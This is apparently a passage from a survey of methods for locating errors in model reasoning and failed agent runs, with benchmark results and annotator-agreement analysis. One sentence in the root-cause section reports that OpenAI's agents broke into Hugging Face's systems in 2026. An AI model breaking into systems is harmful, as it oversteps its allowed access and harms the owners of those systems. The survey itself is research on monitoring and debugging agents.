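Reasoning models often try an approach, notice an error and go back, so a single label for "the first error" can be misleading. He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, use the correction itself to find the error. When a solution reaches the right answer, a language model labels it in three stages:

1. It finds the step where the solution recognises an error, which phrases such as "wait" often reveal.
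2. It finds the earliest step that caused that error.
3. It judges each step between the two, and treats the step that recognises the error as correct.

Suppose the ticket solution went on to correct its expansion and reached 14. The cause would be in step 3 and the recognition in step 6, so steps 3 to 5 would be labelled "incorrect" and the labels would return to "correct" at step 6. Prefix labels would stay "incorrect" after the error. He et al. want the labels to change back because they use them in reinforcement learning, where penalising the correction might teach a model not to correct itself.

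Their method needs less mathematical skill than checking each line, because the solution often contains an explanation of its own mistake. But it can miss errors that aren't mentioned in the solution. For solutions with wrong answers, they instead compare the long reasoning with the short final write-up and mark the steps that appear in both as flawed. That would penalise steps 1 and 2 of the ticket solution along with the faulty expansion, since a write-up would include them all. He and colleagues accept this imprecision as a compromise between penalising every step and judging each one exactly, and they acknowledge that labelling individual steps is unstable.

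### Failed runs by agents

An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web, running a program or sending messages to other agents. A run therefore mixes reasoning, tool calls and replies. If one agent misreads a number on a web page at step 12 and another agent uses that number at step 30, the mistake may show only in the final answer.

Rollouts are often impractical here. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file in order to try again from the same place. They instead compare two versions of a model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The score for an action a in a situation s is

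A(s, a) = β × log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

where π* is the probability that the trained model gives to the action, π_ref is the probability that the earlier version gives to it, and β is a constant from training. A low score means that training made the action less likely, which is a reason to suspect it. Oh and colleagues prove that this equals the action's advantage over the average action if the trained model is optimal for its training objective. Real models only approximate that condition, and an action can be unusual without being wrong.

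Most work on assigning blame for agents' failures uses Who&When, a dataset from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm designed 126 of these systems, each for a particular question, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. For each run, annotators recorded the agent responsible, the step where it made the decisive error, and an explanation.

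Zhang and colleagues write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. To test a mistake by agent i at step t, they imagine keeping all the earlier steps, correcting that action, and adjusting the later actions "to ensure correctness". The mistake is decisive if Z changes from 1 to 0. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest:

t* = min { t : correcting the mistake at step t changes Z from 1 to 0 }

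Unlike the HPFA formula, this one blames only mistakes. But it assumes that every later action goes right, so correcting the very first mistake in a run should make the run succeed whenever the task was possible. The definition therefore picks out the first mistake, even if the agent later repaired it or never used it. That can't be what Zhang and colleagues intend, because they also state that not every mistake leads to failure. In practice, their annotators looked for the most severe mistake, which they describe as a subtle and sometimes subjective judgement.

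The annotation took three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts marked 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels as uncertain, discussed these until they agreed, and then checked one another's work.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the decisive error. The model either read the whole run at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the run contained the error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best method for naming the exact step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the runs from Magentic-One, the best score for the exact step was 8.77 per cent.

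### Tracing what happens to each error

For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators examine 50 failed runs from Who&When and another benchmark. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and judged only one in each run to be critical. The agents later repaired 61.9 per cent of the other 331. Another 31.4 per cent persisted to the end, and 6.6 per cent stayed uncorrected but had no effect. In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number. A checker who stopped at the first error would therefore often stop at one the agent later fixed.

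TRAJDEBUG uses a language model to trace each error through the run. The model first looks for statements or actions that conflict with the task, with earlier evidence or with something else in the same step, and must quote both sides of each conflict. It groups conflicts that concern the same fact or requirement, then checks whether the agent resolved the error and whether its effects show in the outcome. An error that the agent fixed only after using more than half of the run still counts as a possible cause, because the agent may have had too little time left to finish. Of the errors that could have affected the outcome, the model chooses the one that best explains the failure.

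On the 126 algorithm-designed runs of Who&When, TRAJDEBUG found the exact step in 48.41 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run and then answered, found it in 46.83 per cent, a difference of two runs. On the other 58 runs, Claude did better, with 27.59 per cent against 22.41. TRAJDEBUG had its clearest advantage on long programming runs, which averaged about 120 steps, where it found 24.41 per cent of the critical errors and the best models working alone found 17.44 per cent. Tracing each error seems to help most when a run is too long for a model to judge well in one reading.

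### Searching again for an earlier cause

A judge reading a long run may settle on the first plausible cause it finds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to analyse, and repeated readings turned up evidence missed in earlier ones. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee et al., 2026) cites this case in support of a method called Continual Search. After a model gives its first diagnosis, three further prompts tell it to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't yet read. In a control condition, the prompts only ask it to reconsider.

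The team tested this on 50 failed runs with a median record length of 286,000 tokens. The researchers scored judges on classifying the first consequential error, using F1, which penalizes both missed and false labels. Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 when it reconsidered without searching. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 under both conditions, so the instruction to search made no difference for that model.

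A second test, which comes closer to locating a step, asked judges to find the earliest harmful passage in 33 research runs. Continual Search raised Opus 4.8's accuracy from 9.1 to 15.2 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 18.2 to 24.2 per cent, or two more runs in each case. On the short algorithm-designed runs of Who&When (median length 2,400 tokens), the extra prompts often led judges to abandon a correct answer. Raj and colleagues explain that the first reading had already covered most of the evidence, so the later prompts mainly pressured the judge to change its answer.

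### Following dependencies back to the decisive error

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses links between steps, as Mukherjee and colleagues do for mathematics. A language model first records how each step of a run uses earlier instructions, results or conclusions. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it. Finally, it chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have turned the failure into a success. For long runs, it reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

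In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the domestic ranking at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The table from step 12 listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and used the eleventh-place film instead. The links lead back from the wrong count to both earlier steps, and comparing those steps shows that the error first appeared at step 16. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the failure, which matched the human label.

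Deng and colleagues tested DeFA against seven other methods on all 184 Who&When runs, using the same three models for each method. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step and, in brackets, how often its answer was within one step of it. For each model, the middle row gives the results of the other method that identified the exact step most often.

| Method | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
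|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole run at once | 17.9% (46.7%) | 14.7% (46.2%) | 15.8% (46.7%) |
| Best rival method | 43.5% (51.6%) | 39.1% (50.5%) | 42.4% (48.4%) |
| DeFA | 52.7% (57.1%) | 48.9% (55.4%) | 50.0% (56.0%) |

DeFA leads by 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points when the answer must name the exact step, but by less when an answer one step away also counts. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if answers up to three steps away count, reading the whole run at once scores 72.8 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for DeFA.

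The first row looks odd because about three in ten answers missed the labelled step by exactly one. Qi and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each whole Who&When run at once, and their results for the two subsets combine to 34.8 per cent, more than twice the 14.7 per cent that Deng and colleagues report. The two teams may have worded their prompts or numbered the steps differently. Because two tests of the same model on the same runs differ this much, it would be unwise to rank DeFA against TRAJDEBUG by comparing their papers.

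The choice of runs affects accuracy even more. Deng and colleagues also used 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset with an error inserted into each run. DeFA found the exact step in 76.3 to 80.3 per cent of these runs, and even reading the whole run at once found it in 68.3 to 71.7 per cent. Runs in the full dataset average only 7.5 steps, and an inserted error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes itself.

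### Learning from failures without step labels

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without labels marking where they went wrong. SOAP assumes that most steps are ordinary, even in failed runs. It converts each step into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, finds the patterns that ordinary steps tend to share, and gives a high error score to steps that fit selected patterns poorly.

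The steps that look worst are often consequences of an earlier mistake. For example, one wrong click can lead to a string of failed attempts to get back to the right page. SOAP therefore passes part of each later step's score back to the steps it drew on, which it estimates from the model's attention, a measure of how much the model uses each earlier piece of text. If S(i) is the original score of step i and B(i) is the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it, the new score is

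S(i) + γB(i)

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click scores 3 and the failed attempt that follows it scores 4. With γ = 0.5, the click rises to 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, while the failed attempt, as the last step, stays at 4. The blame moves back to the click.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of the Who&When runs. With a Qwen model of 9 billion parameters, it found the exact step in 47.62 per cent of the algorithm-designed runs and 34.48 per cent of those from Magentic-One. The best rival method scored 39.68 and 21.84 per cent on the same runs with the same model. SOAP did not learn its patterns from labelled steps, but the team used labels on another fifth of the runs to choose its settings, including which patterns to use and the value of γ. So someone with a new kind of agent would still need to label some failures, or reuse the old settings without knowing whether they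 suit that agent.

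## How closely experts and models agree on the faulty step

Every score for locating errors compares a checker's answer with a label, usually one written by a person. If two experts name the same step only half the time, a model that matches one of them half the time may be as good as the other expert. BIG-Bench Mistake's annotators agreed almost perfectly, but the researchers had picked puzzles with unambiguous mistakes. Experts agree much less on harder problems.

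### Physicists marking hard problems

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, keeping those that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. The team checked 99 of these closely and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16. After setting nine questions aside for a pilot and dropping others as ill-posed or ambiguous, they had 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Any errors in them were the models' own.

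The team defined the first error as the earliest numbered step that contains a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. The error need not affect the answer. In an example given to annotators, step 2 uses a starting height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. The team chose this rule because judging which error caused the result would have added a second, less reliable decision. An unproved but plausible claim doesn't count as an error, and neither does trying an approach and then dropping it.

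In the pilot, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions after watching a training video. The table shows how often two of them agreed:

| Question | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one? | 64.3% |

The same people, with the same training, were about twice as likely to agree that an error existed as to agree on where it was. They also sorted errors by type, but about three-quarters of their choices fell into two categories, so the team dropped that question from the main study.

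For the main study, physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all of them, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also made its own independent annotation, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6 per cent of the solutions that both had marked, and on whether there was an error for 79.3 per cent. When both named a step, it was the same step 51.4 per cent of the time. Choosing steps at random would have produced 15.1 per cent agreement, so the result is

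(0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

The 51.4 per cent figure probably comes from few cases. The physicists and the models chose the same step, which also matched the final label, for 19 solutions. If they agreed on no other solutions, the figure is 19 out of 37, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

The lead author consulted additional models while settling the disagreements, and did not see which side had proposed each label. In the final labels, 130 solutions have the right answer and no errors, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have the right answer but contain an error.

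### Why careful readers choose different steps

When the pilot annotators discussed their marks, they disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. Suppose a model begins the ticket problem with a guess: "Try 10 adults. That brings in $290, which is too low." The correct figure is $280, but the model is still right to reject the guess, and it never uses the number again. One reader might excuse the mistake because the model abandoned the guess, while another might mark it because the statement is false. Under the team's rule, it counts as an error, but annotators still have to notice it in a passage that seems not to matter.

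Some errors also spread over two lines. Suppose line 3 of the ticket solution says, "Next, multiply the 30 by 8 to remove the bracket", and line 4 gives 12a + 240 − a = 296. A reader could mark line 3 because it leaves out the a, or accept line 3 as true but incomplete and mark line 4, where the false equation appears. In the pilot, about 37 per cent of the pairs who named different steps were only one step apart. If two people chose different steps at random in a ten-step solution, they would be one step apart 20 per cent of the time. Adjacent steps therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of the differing pairs were further apart.

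The size of the steps also matters. The physics team told its models to perform one logical operation per step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematical solutions, started from text in which a blank line marked the end of a step. Some models used blank lines so often that single steps were incomplete thoughts, while others used them so rarely that one step contained several operations. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide all the solutions again more evenly before annotators saw them.

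Even the new steps can contain several operations. In one benchmark problem, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. The next step restates the allowed range, introduces the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and applies it to get cos(−28°). A reader who spots the false rule and one who notices only the false result both mark this step, but they would mark different steps if each operation had its own line.

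Larger steps can therefore raise agreement without anyone becoming better at finding errors. If the ticket solution had two steps instead of five, two people guessing at random would agree half the time instead of a fifth. So agreement rates from datasets with different step sizes aren't directly comparable.

Annotators can also disagree about a step because an earlier one is invalid. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, measured this outside mathematics. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains model-written answers to questions about general knowledge and sport, and to estimation problems such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five people judged each sentence as a separate step. Annotators judging an inference assumed that the stated facts were true, so that false facts would not affect their judgement of the logic. One example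 gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is valid.

The same method doesn't work for invalid inferences. REVEAL leaves the correctness of a logical step undefined if it follows an incorrect one. Overall agreement on logical steps was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, whereas BIG-Bench Mistake's figures were close to 1. Jacovi and colleagues examined the 52 logical steps with the least agreement, where no label got more than two of the five votes. An invalid inference in an earlier step contributed to 15 of these (28.85 per cent). Calculations and units that were hard to check contributed to 42.31 per cent, and unclear references to 30.77 per cent. A step could have several causes. The researchers identified them from the labels and the annotators' comments, so the percentages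 reflect their judgement rather than a controlled test.

Finally, datasets define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, but the physics team didn't count an omission unless it led to a false claim. The earlier proof that n² + n is always even checks only even numbers, but each of its lines is true. A ProcessBench annotator could mark the conclusion as unjustified, but an annotator following the physics team's rule would have no clear reason to mark any line. A model that had learned one rule would lose points when graded by the other.

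### Agreement among model judges

Expert labelling is slow, so some researchers have models do most of it. For *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed labels for 1,496 failed agent runs averaging 26 steps. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the earliest decisive step in each run, a harder task than finding the first false statement.

| Result | Runs | Share |
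|---|---|---|
| All valid answers named the same step | 766 | 51% |
| Two of the three judges named the same step | 346 | 23% |
| Sent to a person | 384 | 26% |

The three judges could agree and still be wrong, because all of them might mistake the same visible symptom for the cause. People reviewed only the disputed runs, so nobody would have caught such an error. Jin and colleagues used the labels to train a model that ranks steps by how likely they are to have caused the failure. Its top choice matched the human label in 33.3 per cent of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. The labels evidently contain useful information, but this test doesn't measure how accurate they are.

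Jin and colleagues excluded two other runs from their Who&When test because the human annotators had blamed the output of a computer terminal, and the new method treats only a model's own actions as possible causes.

### What knowing the answer does to a search for errors

In the physics experiment, eight models then searched the 237 solutions for the first error. They ranged from Qwen3-32B, a relatively weak open model, to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model did this without the reference answer and again with the answer, which the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt also warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The table shows where the models placed their flags on the 107 solutions that contained an error:

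| Position of the flag | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On the first error | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| After the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No flag | 38.3% | 16.5% |

With the answer available, the models identified the exact faulty step more often, by nearly 12 percentage points, mainly because they flagged more of the faulty solutions. When a model did flag one, it named the right step about 42 per cent of the time without the answer and 45 per cent with it. The reported score that corrects for lucky guesses also rose, from 0.199 to 0.306. But that score counts a missed error as a failure, so it also rises when a model flags more faulty solutions but is no better at picking the right step.

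Most of the wrong flags were more than one step away from the labeled step. Accepting flags within one step of the label raised the models' score by 11.1 points when they weren't given the answer, less than the 13.6 points it would have added for randomly placed flags.

The correct answer helped with detection mostly by showing that a solution's conclusion was wrong. It raised the share flagged by 29.9 percentage points among solutions with wrong answers. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share fell by 8.3 points, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0, so it may not have changed at all.

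Detection scores can be misleading because a program can score well without locating the faulty step in any solution. A program that only checked whether each final answer matched the reference would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 88.8 per cent. The eight models averaged 63.7 per cent without the reference answer and 79.6 per cent with it.

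To test how much the models relied on the reference answer, the team gave seven of them false answers. It took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the models that each wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact faulty step when given no answer. The model accepted the same solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, but in only two when given the true one.

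The team then took 50 sound solutions and gave the models a different, wrong answer labelled as correct. The share of solutions flagged as faulty rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9 per cent of the new flags, the models placed the error in a reasoning step rather than the conclusion, so the false answer led them to report errors in sound steps. False answers also misled stronger models. Fable 5 flagged 83.3 per cent of the faulty solutions when given no answer, but only 19.2 per cent when given a false answer that matched the solution's.

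Relying on a correct reference answer can be reasonable, since a wrong conclusion is good evidence of an error somewhere in the solution. But reference answers are sometimes wrong, as they were for 16 of the 99 questions, and a checker that relies on them may approve a faulty solution that contains the same mistake.

The experiment tested models, so it can't show whether seeing the final answer also led PRM800K's labellers to mark errors too late. Models did best when they gave their verdict before seeing the answer and could then revise it, locating 41.8 per cent of the errors exactly. Human labellers could work in the same order as a possible safeguard, though it might not help them.

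### Checking one step at a time

In a further condition, the models saw each solution one step at a time, without the reference answer or any later steps, and judged each new step. The first step they flagged counted as the location of the error. They did worse than when they read the whole solution:

| Measure | Whole solution | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 61.4% |
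| Error located exactly | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Error missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

Some models also raised many false alarms, because one mistaken flag at any step made the whole solution count as faulty. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82 per cent of the sound solutions, while Fable 5 flagged about 3 per cent.

The models judged numbered steps in both conditions, so this result need not contradict the idea that working step by step helps a checker. The main changes were that the models couldn't see later steps and had to make a separate decision each time. A later step can expose an earlier error, as the figure of 5.09 adults does in the ticket solution. A person checking a finished solution can normally look ahead and back, so the result applies better to a monitor that must intervene while a model is still reasoning.

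### Right answers that contain an error

Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contain a false step. The team sorted these errors by their role in the solution:

- Eight occurred in an exploratory passage, or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
- Seven were side claims that the answer didn't need.
- Seven were mistakes in calculation that left the requested result unchanged. In one solution, the same unwanted factor appeared in two parts of the calculation and cancelled out.
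- Two were substantive failures in the argument for the answer.

One of those two solutions concerned the effect of fitting a mute to a violin's bridge. Part of the question was whether the last quantity in a group went up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The last quantity was actually a resonance frequency, which also falls, so the model's answer was correct by luck.

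In this sample, a marked step in a solution with a correct answer rarely meant that the answer lacked support. The labels are less certain here than elsewhere because the lead author assigned 16 of the 24. The annotators could also see the reference answer, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in other solutions with correct answers.

Among solutions with right answers, ProcessBench's annotators found errors much more often when the problems were hard. The rate was 3.5 per cent for GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for MATH, and 32.2 and 51.8 per cent for the two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Harder problems probably produce more faulty reasoning, but ProcessBench also counts missing justifications as errors. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask annotators to record the type of error, so their figures don't show how many of these solutions reached the right answer by luck and how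 many contained a harmless slip.

### How experts labelled ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, 400 of them to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to each of the other three sets. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a test for the job. Zheng and colleagues at first expected them to find errors without help, but annotators who weren't sure how to solve a problem hesitated over their marks, which made the work slower and worse. So the researchers gave them reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers did not have, but still told them to check every step.

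Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth expert marked it, followed by a fifth if there were still not three matching answers. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30 per cent of solutions in all.

The first three experts agreed on 66.7 per cent of the faulty GSM8K solutions kept in the benchmark, but on only 47.8 per cent of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. They agreed more often on sound solutions, at 95.9 per cent for GSM8K and 80.1 per cent for Omni-MATH. Across the whole benchmark, they agreed on about two-thirds of the solutions. Including discarded solutions, they agreed on somewhat less than half of everything they marked.

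### Scores on ProcessBench

The benchmark's main score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of faulty solutions for which a model names the labelled step, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

which stays low unless both are high. On GSM8K, for example, the Math-Shepherd PRM located 32.4 per cent of the errors and accepted 91.7 per cent of the sound solutions. Its score is 47.9, well below the ordinary average of 62. A model that accepts everything scores zero. The score gives no credit for flagging a faulty solution at the wrong step, so a model that marks every error one line late also scores zero.

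When Zheng and colleagues introduced the benchmark, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had the highest average over the four sets, 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, both without special training for the task. Fan and colleagues' own model, which has 4 billion parameters, scores 85.2, up from 60.3 for the Qwen model it started from. These newer results come from one paper's comparison, so they don't establish the best score of 2026.

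Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to check solutions. The model writes out its check, marks each step, and then says whether the solution as a whole is right. Training rewards it only when this overall verdict is correct and gives no direct feedback on the step marks. About 3,200 labelled solutions were enough. The idea is that a model that checks the steps carefully will get the verdict right more often, so training should strengthen careful checking.

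A short piece of information theory supports this. Let Z be the written check, Y the true step labels, D the truth about the whole solution, and R what the model can tell before it writes anything. Fan and colleagues prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the check carries about the step labels. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the verdict is before the check. The second term depends on Pₑ, the rate of wrong verdicts, and is small when that rate is low. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if all the step labels were known. So if the verdict is hard to predict before the check, the model usually gets it right, and the step labels determine it, then the check must contain information about the steps.

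However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. D has only two values, so the right side of the inequality can never exceed one bit, while identifying one of eight equally likely steps takes three. In the ticket solution, a check consisting only of "5.09 people is impossible" would give the right verdict and satisfy the inequality without locating the expansion error. The proof therefore doesn't show that TIPS teaches localisation, and the evidence for that is its score.

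The gains were smaller outside mathematics. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in an agent's run, TIPS raised the same 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. It lowered a larger Qwen model's accuracy on one of the four sets of tasks from 56.8 to 53.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues predict weaker results when correct steps don't determine whether a task succeeds, which may partly explain these results.

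### Solving a problem and finding an error

The ProcessBench results also suggest that solving problems and locating errors are partly separate skills. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 45.5, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.2. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model seems to have approved almost every GSM8K solution, since it accepted all the sound ones but located only 15.5 per cent of the errors.

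Zheng and colleagues then trained that 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K's human labels, and its average score rose from 19.9 to 56.5. The model presumably already had much of the mathematical knowledge needed to find the errors, but had to learn to use it for checking. This fits Srivatsa and colleagues' finding that their best problem-solver was among the worst at finding other people's mistakes.

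The large improvement from TIPS is less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Fan and colleagues trained and tested their model on judging solutions, so their comparison with larger models doesn't show which model could solve more of the problems.

### How disagreement limits a score

A perfect score on ProcessBench would mean matching the majority of experts every time, which no single expert did. The published agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how well a typical annotator would have scored. When the first three experts agreed, all their marks match the label. When a fourth was needed, three of the four match, and when a fifth was needed, three of the five. On faulty Omni-MATH solutions, that gives

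47.8 + 0.75 × 25.6 + 0.6 × 26.6 ≈ 83 per cent

The same calculation for sound solutions gives 94 per cent, and the two combine to a score of 88. The table compares these estimates with two of the models:

| Problem set | Typical annotator (estimate) | o1-mini | TIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94 | 93.2 | 89.5 |
| MATH | 92 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 90 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 88 | 82.4 | 80.0 |

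The annotators' estimated scores are too high, because each expert's mark helped decide the label and the most disputed solutions are missing. An expert who didn't help label the solutions would probably score lower. The models' scores are therefore already close to the level at which individual experts differ, at least on the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. Above about 90, a higher score could mean that a model finds more errors, or only that it has learned where these annotators tend to mark them.

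Similar caution applies to small differences between methods. PRO's largest gain in locating errors on the GSM8K solutions was 5.8 points, and by the same estimate a typical annotator's marks differ from the final labels on about 10 per cent of those faulty solutions. A method could gain a few points by picking the step most annotators chose when either of two adjacent steps could reasonably be marked as the error.

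Disagreement also lowers the scores in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. On the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models chose the same step as the final label, the eight checkers located 38.2 per cent of the errors without the answer and 63.2 per cent with it. Over all the faulty solutions, they located 26.1 and 37.9 per cent. Errors that everyone places at the same step are probably easier to find, which explains some of the difference. The rest may come from cases where a checker chose a reasonable step that didn't match the final label.

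A benchmark could reduce this problem by accepting any step that a competent expert might name, as PRM800K's researchers did when they tested their labellers. This would stop penalising defensible answers but make lucky guesses more likely to count, so the score would need a correction for chance. Publishing every annotator's mark would let readers apply either standard. It would also show how models do on the solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, where five experts couldn't agree on a step.
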